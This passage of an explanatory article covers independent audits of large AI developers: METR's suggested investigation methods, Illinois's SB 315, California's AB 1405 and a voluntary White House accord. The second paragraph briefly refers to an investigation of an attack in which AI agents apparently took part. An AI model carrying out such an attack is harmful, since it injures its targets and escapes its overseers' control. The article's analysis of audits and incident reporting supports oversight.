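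The researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and says researchers could publish the basic facts sooner if they did a narrower one.

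The outside investigation at OpenAI the following month fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, and the terms of their investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it isn't enough to conclude that the danger has passed.

### Audit duties in law and in the White House accord

OpenAI admitted those investigators voluntarily and set the terms. Illinois will require regular independent audits of the largest AI developers from 1 January 2028, under SB 315, which was signed in July 2026. It is the first US state to mandate such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

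The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

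The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements and examines its internal controls in detail. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies, which would make them harder to compare with records from elsewhere. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's Attorney General enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million, rising to as much as $3 million in some cases, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

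The Act sets the framework's topics, but the developer writes the commitments and so still has some incentive to promise less. The rule on reporting incidents has a similar weakness. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer with poor monitoring may report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

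California has regulated the auditors instead. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may assess the internal controls a company needs for its AI systems to comply with state law. These auditors can't audit their own work, and must keep the documents behind their conclusions for at least ten years. The law doesn't itself require any company to have an audit. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed it together with SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

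California's law handles missing evidence better than Illinois's. It requires registered auditors to report any matters within scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. The Illinois Act requires the report to describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, but doesn't specifically require a list of what was missing. Illinois auditors should include one anyway, because readers otherwise can't tell a control that passed from one that nobody could test.

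The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Illinois lets developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. A voluntary accord seems unlikely to qualify, so signatories that meet the Illinois thresholds will probably need the state audit from 2028.
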